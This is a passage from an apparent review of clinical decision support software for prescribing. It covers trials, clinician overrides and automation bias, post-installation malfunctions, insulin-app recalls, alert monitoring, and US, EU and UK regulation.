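Over a year, 21.9% of the intervention group and 22.4% of the control group had a drug-related hospital admission (hazard ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.77 to 1.17). In the intervention group, 172 patients died, compared with 203 in the slightly larger control group, a difference that could also be due to chance.

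The advice may have been right but had too little effect to detect. Only 491 of the 963 patients in the intervention group (51%) had a change. If the changes cut admissions by 20% in those patients, the rate for the whole group would fall by about 10%. Blum and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall of 30%, and its result cannot rule out a fall of 10%. Even when they left out patients without any change, the hazard ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.19.

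A second trial had a similar outcome. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Use of an electronic decision support tool to reduce polypharmacy* summarises a study of 3,904 older people in which software-assisted review reduced the number of drugs they took without making them worse off. The results for unplanned admissions and deaths over two years were inconclusive. Samal and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis of many kinds of decision support that found the same pattern, with small improvements in prescribing and testing but none in clinical outcomes.

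### When clinicians override advice

Override rates are high and easy to collect from computer logs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, gives average rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, so the rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of the advice.

Two studies differed widely in how many overrides reviewers considered appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, physicians overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function, and reviewers considered only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Many of the appropriate overrides concerned patients whose kidney function had dipped only briefly. Forty prescribers accounted for almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of those.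 In the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, reviewers judged nearly all the overrides justified.

Clinicians in the kidney disease trial had to record reasons for their decisions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and postponed another 182 to the next visit. The most common reason for overriding was a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement. This was often sensible, because the alert used the first reading of the visit, which tends to be too high. Other clinicians wrote that the patient had already had a severe allergic reaction or high potassium on the recommended drug, or had normal blood pressure readings at home.

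Some overrides were due to the timing of the alert, not the quality of the advice. The alert appeared as soon as the clinician opened the record, often before they had spoken with the patient. One clinician wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early."

Clinicians were especially reluctant to raise a dose from within the alert. Orders they accepted there went into a basket and still needed a signature. They signed 33% of these orders to start an ACE inhibitor but only 12% of those to increase one. Yet clinicians took more of the recommended actions in the alert group, so some probably dismissed the alert and later ordered the treatment themselves, an effect that a log of clicks would not show.

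A study of 487 alerts about drugs for patients with acute kidney injury shows how much the result depends on what researchers count. Allison McCoy and colleagues at Vanderbilt University reviewed both the alerts and the doctors' responses, according to *JAMIA*, HealthExec's news report on the study.

| What the researchers counted | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Doctor overrode the alert at first | 400 (82%) |
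| Drug changed or stopped within 24 hours | 228 (47%) |
| Alert should not have appeared | 96 (20%) |
| Doctor's response was inappropriate | 82 (17%) |

Reviewers judged at least 318 of the 400 overrides (80%) appropriate, even if all 82 inappropriate responses were overrides. Many doctors seem to have dismissed the alert and dealt with the drug later, although some may have done so without the alert, as with the Dutch medication alerts. The reviewers initially disagreed with each other about 22% of the responses but then reached a consensus.

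Comparing clinicians who see alerts with clinicians who do not avoids some of these problems. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* summarises a study of kidney-related dose advice in an emergency department. The advice helped even though doctors often did not follow it. They failed to reduce the dose appropriately after 31 of 73 alerts (42%), compared with 34 of 46 (74%) in the control group.

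### When clinicians accept wrong advice

Clinicians can also make the opposite error of following wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias when it comes from relying too much on a computer. This is harder to find in a log than overriding correct advice, because a wrong recommendation that a doctor accepts looks like a success. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that the advice is good, and reviewers need to sample accepted advice as well as overrides.

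Researchers can plant wrong advice to measure how often people accept it. In the Exandra study, reviewers accepted 12% of the planted advice. Those reviewers were looking for mistakes and had no patients waiting. Busy clinicians might miss more, although they would also know their patients better.

In the kidney disease trial, clinicians apparently signed some real prescriptions by mistake. Samal and colleagues checked eight orders that clinicians had later cancelled as errors, and patients had pointed out four of them. One patient saw losartan 50 mg, the dose the software advised for people allergic to ACE inhibitors, on a list of current medicines but had never taken it. The clinician replied that it was probably a misunderstanding. The pre-ticked orders that encouraged clinicians to treat high blood pressure may also have made such mistakes easier. Four is a minimum, since other patients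 may simply have taken the tablets.

### Testing clinicians with and without advice

Before a trial, researchers can test clinicians and software together on paper cases. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with eight clinicians and 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. The advice came from a machine-learning system, but the method would work equally well for rule-based software.

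Each clinician first chose insulin doses without the software's advice. At least a week later, the clinician saw the same cases with the software's dose, and after another gap, saw them with both the dose and the software's reasons for it. Nobody told the clinicians that the cases were repeats. The reference standard was the dose recommended by a panel of three specialists.

| | No advice | Dose only | Dose and reasons |
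|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the panel's dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Clinician's confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 units was statistically significant. Seeing the dose alone led to a smaller improvement that was not significant, but it made clinicians significantly more confident, which is a concern if the software is sometimes wrong. Most of the improvement in accuracy was among the four junior clinicians. The four senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, although their confidence also rose.

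All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from remembering a case. If half of them had started with the advice, the researchers could have separated the effect of the advice from the effect of repetition.

He and colleagues also replaced the software's reasons with nonsense in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. They scored the benefit of the advice by combining accuracy and confidence. The benefit shrank when the reasons were faulty and sometimes turned into harm, particularly for junior clinicians. They didn't change the recommended doses, so this part of the study measured the effect of bad explanations, not how often clinicians accept a wrong dose.

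To measure that, researchers must include cases where the software recommends a wrong dose and report those cases separately. Suppose clinicians working alone choose an acceptable dose in 80 of 100 cases, and the software's advice is right in 90 and wrong in the other ten.

| | Acceptable doses without advice | Acceptable doses with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (90 cases) | 72 (80%) | 86 (96%) |
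| Software wrong (10 cases) | 8 (80%) | 4 (40%) |
| All 100 cases | 80 (80%) | 90 (90%) |

The advice halves the total number of errors, from 20 to 10, but triples the errors in cases where the software is wrong, from two to six. If those six include a doubled lisinopril dose for a patient with a potassium of 5.8, the lower total may not be worth the added risk. The proportion of planted errors also matters, because clinicians who see a wrong dose in every second case will soon distrust the software and check everything. They are unlikely to do that on a ward where its advice has been right for months.

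## Malfunctions after installation

A trial tests one version of the software with one set of codes and settings. After installation, staff add drugs, rename laboratory tests, upgrade linked programs and edit the rules. Any of these changes can cause a malfunction, in which the installed software fails to give the advice its designers intended.

Suppose a laboratory gives its potassium test a new code, and nobody tells the team that maintains the invented lisinopril rule. The program still searches for the old code. Within about two weeks, every potassium result it can find is out of date, so it advises keeping the dose and requesting a blood test for every patient. Doctors order the test, the result arrives under the new code, and the software requests another. It no longer advises increasing the dose, or halving it even if the new result is 5.8.

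### An alert that faded over three years

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced a fault of this kind at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can disturb the thyroid gland. The hospital's software advised a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

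1. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40.
2. For the first year, the change had no visible effect. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, and new patients had not taken it long enough to need the alert.
3. The number of alerts then fell slowly, as patients with the old code stopped the drug and others started it under the new one.
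4. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the software and chose this alert as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients.
5. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

During those three years the alert appeared 23,519 times. The researchers estimate from its normal pattern that it should have appeared 33,293 times, so about 29% of the expected alerts were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller than the number of missing alerts, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

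Rerunning an old test case after the code change might not have exposed the fault, because a test patient created before November 2009 would still have had code 40 and triggered the alert. The testers would have needed a new patient with a new amiodarone order whose start date was more than a year in the past.

### Why missing advice goes unnoticed

After this discovery, the Boston team graphed the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. The table compares the amiodarone fault with three others the team investigated.

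| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | Drug code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | Over 3 years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by mistake | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| All alerts | Software upgrade | 859,182 unwanted alerts | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drug for heart disease | Linked drug classification service failed | 69,592 unwanted alerts | 19 days |

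In both cases, users quickly reported large numbers of unwanted alerts. After the upgrade, alerts in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy recommended a mammogram and several drugs, which any doctor would recognise as wrong. In the antiplatelet case, the classification service no longer listed any drugs as antiplatelets after it restarted, so the software recommended antiplatelets for patients who were already taking one.

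The lead alert stopped because someone had added conditions on sex and smoking without specifying which values should count, so the conditions could never be met. Someone removed them in 2011, but neither edit appeared in the change log, and the team had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened.

When no alert appears, a doctor usually can't tell whether the patient is fine or the rule is broken. To notice that a thyroid test alert is missing, for example, the doctor would have to remember that the patient needs the test. The patients most likely to be harmed are those whose doctors have forgotten, and those doctors have no reason to report a fault.

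Clinicians may also relax their own checks if they trust the software to catch mistakes. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) describes a large South Korean hospital that installed software to warn about or block unsafe orders for high-risk drugs. Nine orders above the maximum dose still occurred. The hospital re-examined the program and found an error, and no more such orders appeared after the repair.

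### Eye drops, nasal sprays and injections

A rule can also fail when nobody has changed it or any existing code. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving how a patient takes a drug. Three led to missing alerts and six to unwanted alerts or wrongly selected patients.

One alert was meant to suggest smoking-cessation treatment for smokers who were not already receiving any. The software identified such treatments from a list of ingredients that included varenicline. In 2021, American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. Once the spray was in the hospital's drug database, the software automatically counted it as a smoking-cessation treatment, so smokers who used it no longer triggered the alert. One of the researchers discovered the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement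 for the spray.

At several organisations, the software did not advise a beta-blocker for heart patients who used timolol eye drops for glaucoma. Timolol is a beta-blocker, so the software treated these patients as if they already took one for the heart.

Most of the unwanted alerts also came from rules that ignored the route of administration. One advised monitoring blood levels of cyclosporine, which makes sense for transplant patients who swallow the drug but not for people who use it as eye drops. A user who overrode the alert commented, "cyclosporine is eye drops!" User comments revealed three of the nine faults, and all three were unwanted alerts.

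Restricting every rule by route would not solve the problem. One organisation's software ignored duplicate drugs if the patient received them by different routes. That is reasonable for an antifungal shampoo and tablet, but the software also gave no alert when a patient on an oral anticoagulant received a second one by injection. Wright and colleagues recommend deciding drug by drug whether to restrict a rule by route, searching existing lists for drugs that appear in both whole-body and local forms, and checking the lists whenever a drug becomes available by a new route.

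A list can also leave out a drug that belongs on it. Prictor's legal scenario, adapted from an American case report, involves a database that puts drugs with both alpha- and beta-blocking effects in a separate class, so a rule that checks only the beta-blocker class recommends a second beta-blocker for a patient who already takes one.

### When data or medical practice changes

Rules that work as written can still give wrong advice when another system sends them faulty data. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been replacing its record system site by site, and both the old and new systems send drug data to a shared store. Some codes from the new system were wrong, so hospitals still on the old system could check for interactions and allergies using the wrong drug. The VA inspector general reported on the new system's pharmacy problems in *Electronic Health Record Modernization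 Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024). According to FedScoop's *VA has ‘unresolved’ patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says*, nobody had tested whether drug and allergy data were still accurate after reaching the store. According to The Hospitalist, a patch in April 2023 corrected the codes on new mail-order prescriptions but not the codes already stored since October 2020.

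A speaker at a U.S. Congress hearing warned that the problem might affect at least 250,000 veterans, roughly the number who had a drug order or allergy recorded in the new system by September 2023. This figure counts people who might be at risk if they visited a hospital using the old system, not people known to have a wrong code.

Advice can also become outdated even if the software and its data stay the same. Prictor's examples are a revised guideline and a new contraindication that developers are slow to add. Regression tests will still pass if nobody has updated their stored answers, and alert counts may not change. Someone therefore has to follow the medical literature and review the rules regularly. Prictor also recommends showing clinicians the source of the advice and how current it is.

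### Recalls and safety notices

Official notices describe similar faults in software that calculates doses. The first two products in the table are apps for people with diabetes, and the other two are used by hospital staff.

| Product | Fault | Reach | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 Android app, 2023 | Ignored a decimal point typed first | 28,919 devices in the US | 2 injuries, no deaths |
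| Accu-Chek Connect, 2017 | Units could change with the phone's region setting | 67,040 users of one version | Not stated |
| EndoTool IV, 2019 | Insulin doses too high | 83 downloads | Not stated |
| Epic decision support, 2024 | Calculated dose could disappear after edits | Not stated | Not stated |

FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* describes a number-entry fault in an app that suggests an insulin dose, which the user can change. A user who typed ".2" would see 2 units, and one who typed ".20" could see 20 units, 100 times the intended dose. Testers who always typed "0.2" would never have found the fault. The wrong number appeared on the confirmation screen, so some users probably caught it. FDA put the recall in its most serious class. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) concerns another number-entry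 fault, in the iPhone version of the app.

The Accu-Chek fault also depended on how people used their phones. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall AccuChek Connect Diabetes Management App* (2018) warns that after the units changed, users might enter the wrong amount of carbohydrate, which the app uses to calculate the insulin dose.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Monarch Medical Technologies EndoTool IV* (2019) attributes the high insulin doses to "software change control", the company's process for managing changes to its program. The company sent hospitals a tip card reminding staff to use clinical judgement when following the software's advice. The reminder might prevent a huge overdose, but a nurse could easily accept a dose that was only slightly too high. The recall record does not give the size of the errors, and the 83 downloads could represent many more than 83 patients.

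Epic's *Patient Safety Escalation* (2024) describes a fault that occurs after an unusual sequence of actions. In the example, a baby's recorded weight rises from 3 to 4 kg, so an oxycodone order of 0.1 mg/kg should give 0.4 mg. A clinician changes the order to a fixed dose and then back to 0.1 mg/kg, and edits a paracetamol order before signing both. The software restores the baby's weight to the oxycodone order but does not recalculate the dose. A pharmacist can still approve the order, because the software checks for a weight but not for a calculated dose. When a nurse scans a 5 mg cup, the software enters 5 mg as the dose, more than 12 times the intended amount. The screen still shows the original 0.1 mg/kg, but no warning appears.

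A test that placed the order only once would have missed the fault. The fault affects only hospitals that allow certain edits to existing orders, so a hospital that doesn't allow them could repeat the sequence and find nothing. Epic released a correction and, for hospitals that had not yet installed it, offered an alert that detects the missing dose.

Injury reports cannot show how often a fault causes harm. Two reported injuries among 28,919 devices do not give an injury rate, because some users never typed a dose that way and others may have had low blood glucose without suspecting the app.

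### How common malfunctions are

The Boston team also surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had at least one a year. The most common causes were upgrades of the record system and changes to codes or data fields, each reported by 18 officers. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, ongoing tests at nine, and reports on the software's performance at six. Eighteen officers had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

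Officers who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so 27 out of 29 may be too high for hospitals in general. But the officers could report only the faults they had found. They relied mostly on users, who are much better at noticing unwanted alerts than missing ones, so missing alerts are probably under-represented. David Bates, one of the Boston researchers, calls the known faults the "tip of the iceberg" in Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*. Wright, Ai and colleagues later found similar faults across organisations and record systems (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018).

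A search of one hospital's records gives a rough minimum for how often alerts malfunction. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of counts for 226 alerts in Portland, Oregon. It confirmed four malfunctions, none of which users or analysts had noticed. At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about one malfunction a year. If nine other unexplained changes in the counts were also malfunctions, the rate would be nearly four a year. Neither figure includes faults that left the counts looking normal.

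### Choosing which checks to switch on

Hospitals that buy the same software may use different parts of it. *Interprofessional Evaluation of a Medication Clinical Decision Support System Prior to Implementation* describes how Erlangen University Hospital in Germany tested Meona, a commercial prescribing system with 19 types of medication check. A group of doctors, pharmacists, nurses and computer specialists chose ten of the checks and tried them on invented cases in a copy of the system.

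They found several gaps:

- The maximum-dose check looked at each line of a prescription separately. A patient could receive 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day on one line and 1,200 mg on another without an alert for the total.
- The duplicate-drug check compared only drugs due at the same time of day, so it missed one ACE inhibitor in the morning and another in the evening.
- The kidney function check sometimes calculated doses that nobody could give in practice, such as 46.8 mg of the diabetes drug sitagliptin.

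The group switched off three of the ten checks, including the one for maximum doses. Of the other seven, four interrupt the doctor and three appear only on request. The manufacturer added the on-demand setting at the group's request. It also made the software show which checks were active, as the group had asked, so that staff would not assume every check had been run when no warning appeared.

Switching off the maximum-dose check avoids false reassurance about split prescriptions, but it removes warnings about overdoses on a single line. The group had not yet tested its settings on routine patient data, so it is unclear whether the settings made patients safer.

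Among 11 German university hospitals using Meona, the number of active checks ranged from 4 to 18 out of 19. The same patient could therefore trigger an alert at one hospital and none at another. A good result for Meona at one hospital may be weak evidence of its safety at a hospital with different settings.

### Testing the live system

Wright and colleagues recommended in 2016 that hospitals test rules, including those nobody meant to change, in the live system after every rule change and major upgrade. Someone other than the person who built the rule should do the testing.

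The Dallas centre that automated its tests during development also runs them in the live system, where any failure creates a repair request. The tests that Basit and colleagues describe compare an alert's stored settings with its specification, so they could have caught the accidental edit to the Boston lead alert. They would probably have missed the amiodarone fault, because only the drug code had changed and the rule still matched its specification. Basit and colleagues had not yet measured whether the tests reduced malfunctions.

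Simulated orders can reveal faults that a check of settings misses, because they test the rule, the drug list and the hospital's settings together. In the United States, the Leapfrog test rates hospitals' installed prescribing systems on how they handle patient test cases. The Erlangen group suggests adopting the method in Germany to compare hospitals and encourage more consistent settings. A high score would still apply only to the orders tested and the system as it was that day. The test would also need to include edits to existing orders to catch a fault like Epic's.

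### Screening alerts that staff override

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic method for screening many alerts at once. The researchers examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted hospital staff between January and June 2023. Eleven of these accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had stable counts, and the counts for the other three had risen sharply. A panel of more than 30 specialists then reviewed the most overridden alerts.

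One of the three rising alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection. The team found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to the software. The rise had begun around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Many nurses also felt that the alert was about someone else's job. The researchers recommended showing it only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

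Al Wahsh and colleagues define a malfunction broadly, as any undesired output during clinical work, so their list includes alerts that worked as designed but that staff nearly always dismissed. The panel linked four of the eight stable alerts to regulatory requirements, so a hospital can't simply switch those four off. The screening left out drug interaction and allergy alerts. Because it started with the alerts that staff overrode most, it was unlikely to find an alert that had stopped appearing.

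### Monitoring alert counts

Monitoring how often alerts appear can reveal missing ones. In Portland, an alert about the anticoagulant enoxaparin had appeared roughly 60 to 100 times a month for several years, then began appearing fewer than ten times a month. It depended on a dummy entry in the drug list, which pharmacy staff had replaced with the real drug during routine maintenance. Another alert, about flu vaccination, was missing for two winters because staff had forgotten to switch it back on.

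Hospitals can automate part of this work with control charts, which flag counts outside their usual range. A monthly count typically varies at random by about the square root of its average. An alert that fires 80 times a month on average therefore varies by about nine, and a chart with limits at three times that would flag any month below about 53 or above about 107. Other tests flag smaller, lasting changes, such as eight months in a row below the average.

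Kassakian and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29% for these charts. They measured both against one expert's opinion of which graphs looked unusual, not against confirmed malfunctions. The charts flagged 62 alerts, and the team confirmed only three of them (about 5%) as malfunctions. The team could use the charts for only 154 of the 226 alerts, because the other 72 lacked a stable enough pattern. The flu alert was apparently among those 72, and the expert found it by eye.

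Counts also cannot reveal an alert that has never worked properly, because its faulty count looks normal. They are slow to reveal faults in rare alerts, which include some of the most important dose warnings. An alert that appears once a month on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given month even when it works, and this chance falls to 5% only after about three months. A simulated overdose order entered every week could reveal the same fault within a week.

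## What regulators ask for before release

A developer may need to show a regulator evidence before any hospital installs the software. How much evidence depends on whether the law treats the software as a medical device.

### The four US conditions

In December 2016, the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some decision support from regulation as a device. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

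1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

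FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current interpretation. This guidance, issued on 29 January, makes a minor correction to the 6 January version. It is not binding, so developers can take another approach that satisfies the law.

The first condition separates single results from streams of data. One laboratory glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a "pattern". A potassium result in a patient's record is also medical information, but software that calculates the potassium level from a chemical reaction in the laboratory is a device.

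The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and the daily home readings used in heart failure fall between them. In its examples, the FDA accepts software that uses a lung patient's average daily steps but not software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse readings. It also considers software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily heart rate and blood pressure to be a device, but because of the urgency and specificity of the output, not because of the readings.

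The third condition allows software to give a clinician a list of treatment options, even in order of priority, but not a specific instruction. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example in the guidance is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

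For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what data it uses, how its developers built and validated it, and what information is missing for the patient in question. Advice for urgent decisions does not meet this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it.

### Lisinopril for a doctor, insulin for a patient

The table applies the conditions to the invented lisinopril rule and to an app that uses a continuous glucose monitor to send insulin doses straight to a patient.

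| Condition | Lisinopril advice shown to a doctor | Insulin dose sent to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met: single blood results and a clinic blood pressure | Not met: the glucose readings are a pattern |
| Uses medical information | Met | Not met, for the same reason |
| Gives recommendations to a professional | Met if it offers options | Not met: the user is a patient |
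| Lets the professional review the basis | Met if it shows the data and the rule | Not met: no professional reviews each dose |

The insulin app is therefore a device. It would be one even without the glucose monitor, because the FDA's list of devices includes an app that calculates a patient's mealtime insulin from carbohydrate intake, a single glucose reading and planned exercise.

The lisinopril advice is less clear-cut because the FDA's concession for a single appropriate option may not apply. For the woman on 5 mg, the software gives only one instruction, "raise to 10 mg", but a doctor might reasonably keep the dose or add another drug first. The developer could list all the reasonable options, but reviewers would then have no single choice to judge, as with the opioid version of ATHENA.

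Rule-based software can meet the fourth condition more easily than most learned models. The screen could show that the potassium was 4.6 six days ago, which line of the rule applied, and which version of the guideline the rule came from. In the FDA's example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and whether any expected data were missing.

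However, a clinician who can check the advice may not do so. In the Boston kidney disease trial, clinicians apparently signed some preselected orders by mistake. The FDA warns about such automation bias and says clinicians may also miss a problem because no prompt appeared. It suggests that some developers may need usability tests. But the legal condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer can meet it without measuring how often clinicians check the advice.

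If the lisinopril software meets all four conditions, its developer does not need FDA clearance. The FDA recommends describing the validation studies to users but does not require a minimum accuracy or a particular kind of study. A developer could test the software on only a few cases, describe those tests honestly and release the product.

### What clearance involves

Developers of moderate-risk devices usually apply for 510(k) clearance. They must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate, but they do not necessarily need a trial showing that patients do better.

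UpDoc is a rule-based app for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the consultancy Innolitics, it gives patients insulin instructions using fixed algorithms and limits set by their clinician. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025). The clearance letter places it in class II, the middle of three risk classes, under a regulation written for calculators of normal lung function.

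The predicate may be the developer's own earlier product. The predicate for iSage Rx, which adjusts long-acting insulin, was a previous version of the same software (Innolitics, 2024). DreaMed compared its endo.digital platform with its earlier product, Advisor Pro. Innolitics reports that Advisor Pro's 2019 clearance drew on a survey of 17 experts. A comparison with an earlier product can show that a new version is no worse, but any weakness in the evidence for the earlier product remains.

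The public may also learn little about the tests. In its public summary for endo.digital, DreaMed reports that all results met criteria set in advance, but Innolitics points out that the summary does not disclose the tests or the criteria. The full application usually contains more detail.

Software that advises on insulin doses has some requirements of its own. FDA's *Special 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a later version of endo.digital under both the lung-function regulation and one for "insulin therapy adjustment" devices. According to Innolitics, labels for insulin adjustment devices must describe the required data, the dosing advice and the device's limitations, including how to prevent problems such as those caused by a change of time zone. After such a change, an app could put last night's glucose readings at the wrong hour and change the wrong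 dose.

### DreaMed MODI

In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* that the FDA had cleared MODI, a prescription app from DreaMed. The app sends insulin doses to the patient's phone without requiring a doctor to enter initial settings or approve each change. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*, adds that the app uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor and a record of the patient's injections. The clearance covers adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin, with or without mealtime insulin.

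The Jerusalem Post does not name the predicate or the tests that supported the clearance, so its report does not show whether the FDA relied on surveys of experts, as it did for Advisor Pro, or on results from patients.

DreaMed had some patient data by then. It announced in a March 2026 press release that a clinical investigation in Slovenia had shown safe glucose levels and better control (DreaMed, 2026). At that time, the company described MODI as a product for adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, so the cleared use is narrower. The evidence for type 1 may have been weaker, or DreaMed may have applied for type 2 first.

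A larger study was still under way when the FDA cleared the app. Clinical Trials Finder's *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes* lists a trial with 102 participants that began on 25 May 2026. They spend two weeks on their standard treatment and then 13 weeks using MODI. WhichTrial's listing of the same trial gives an expected completion date of January 2027, so the full results cannot have supported the clearance.

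Even good results from this trial would leave questions open. It has no control group, and if none of the 102 participants had severe hypoglycaemia, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% over 13 weeks, by the 3 ÷ n shortcut. Some participants have type 1 diabetes, so fewer than 102 have the type that the clearance covers.

DreaMed's earlier trial of Advisor Pro cannot provide the missing safety evidence for MODI, because a doctor approved the settings before patients received them. With MODI, the patient is the last person who can stop a wrong dose. A useful safety study would count every dose that a specialist would have blocked, including those that caused no harm.

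### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law treats more prescribing software as a medical device than US law does. In a 2017 case involving Philips, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA's guidance lists alerts about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can fall outside the definition of a device.

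Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation assigns software to a risk class. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Dosing advice usually ends up in class IIa or IIb, although a literal reading of the rule would put nearly all insulin and warfarin advice in class III, because an overdose can kill. The usual classification is lower because EU guidance also considers how far the software determines treatment and how serious the patient's condition is. In either class, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the software is sold.

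That evidence includes a clinical evaluation, which EU guidance for software divides into three parts:

- **Valid clinical association:** guidelines, studies or other evidence support the link between the software's output and the patient's condition.
- **Technical performance:** the software reliably produces the right output from its inputs, which is close to verification.
- **Clinical performance:** the output is useful for the intended patients in the intended setting, which is close to validation.

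The manufacturer must justify its choice of evidence and keep collecting data after release. The Regulation sets no general accuracy threshold, and software in class IIa or IIb does not always need a new trial.

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from older EU directives, which put much decision support software in class I, the lowest-risk class. The manufacturer of a class I product must still evaluate the clinical evidence but can declare compliance itself. Britain's regulator has proposed moving much of this software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

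NHS England has separate clinical safety standards that can apply even if the software is not a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs the software. Both require a log of possible hazards, a written argument that the remaining risks are acceptable, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. For the lisinopril rule, a hospital could list a change in the laboratory's potassium code as a hazard and name the person who must test the rule afterwards. A manufacturer's accuracy study would not cover that risk, because each hospital has its own codes and settings.

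The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers only some rule-based software. It is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably excludes the lisinopril rule. It may cover more elaborate rule-based software that draws its own inferences from encoded expert knowledge. Software that combines rules with a learned model, like the anticoagulant system in Seoul, would generally be covered if sold in the EU.

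### Reporting guidelines

Regulators and hospitals can judge a study only if its report is complete. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a checklist for reporting early studies in which clinicians use AI-based decision support on real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers can also use it for studies of rule-based software, as Marcolino and colleagues did for the Brazilian warfarin software.

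The checklist covers information that an accuracy figure leaves out, such as who used the software and what training they had, how often they agreed with the advice, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. If a team fixed a dosing rule halfway through, for instance, readers need to know which results came from the earlier version.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist and sets no accuracy threshold. Researchers could complete every item and still report that half of the software's advice was wrong. Following the checklist makes a study easier to judge, but developers misuse it if they cite it as evidence that their software is safe.

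### The dispute over lighter regulation

Supporters of the software, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions with no clear basis in the law and held back new products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's commissioner said when announcing the January 2026 revision that it was intended to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

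The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, though it still refers developers to an international document with the same title. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the changes as a significant shift.

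Delaying release can also harm patients. If software would find heart failure patients whose doses are too low, each month spent waiting for clearance leaves some of them at higher risk of hospital admission. Hospitals also need to adapt rules to their own drug lists and laboratories. If every edit needed a regulator's approval, a hospital might leave a known fault in place for months.

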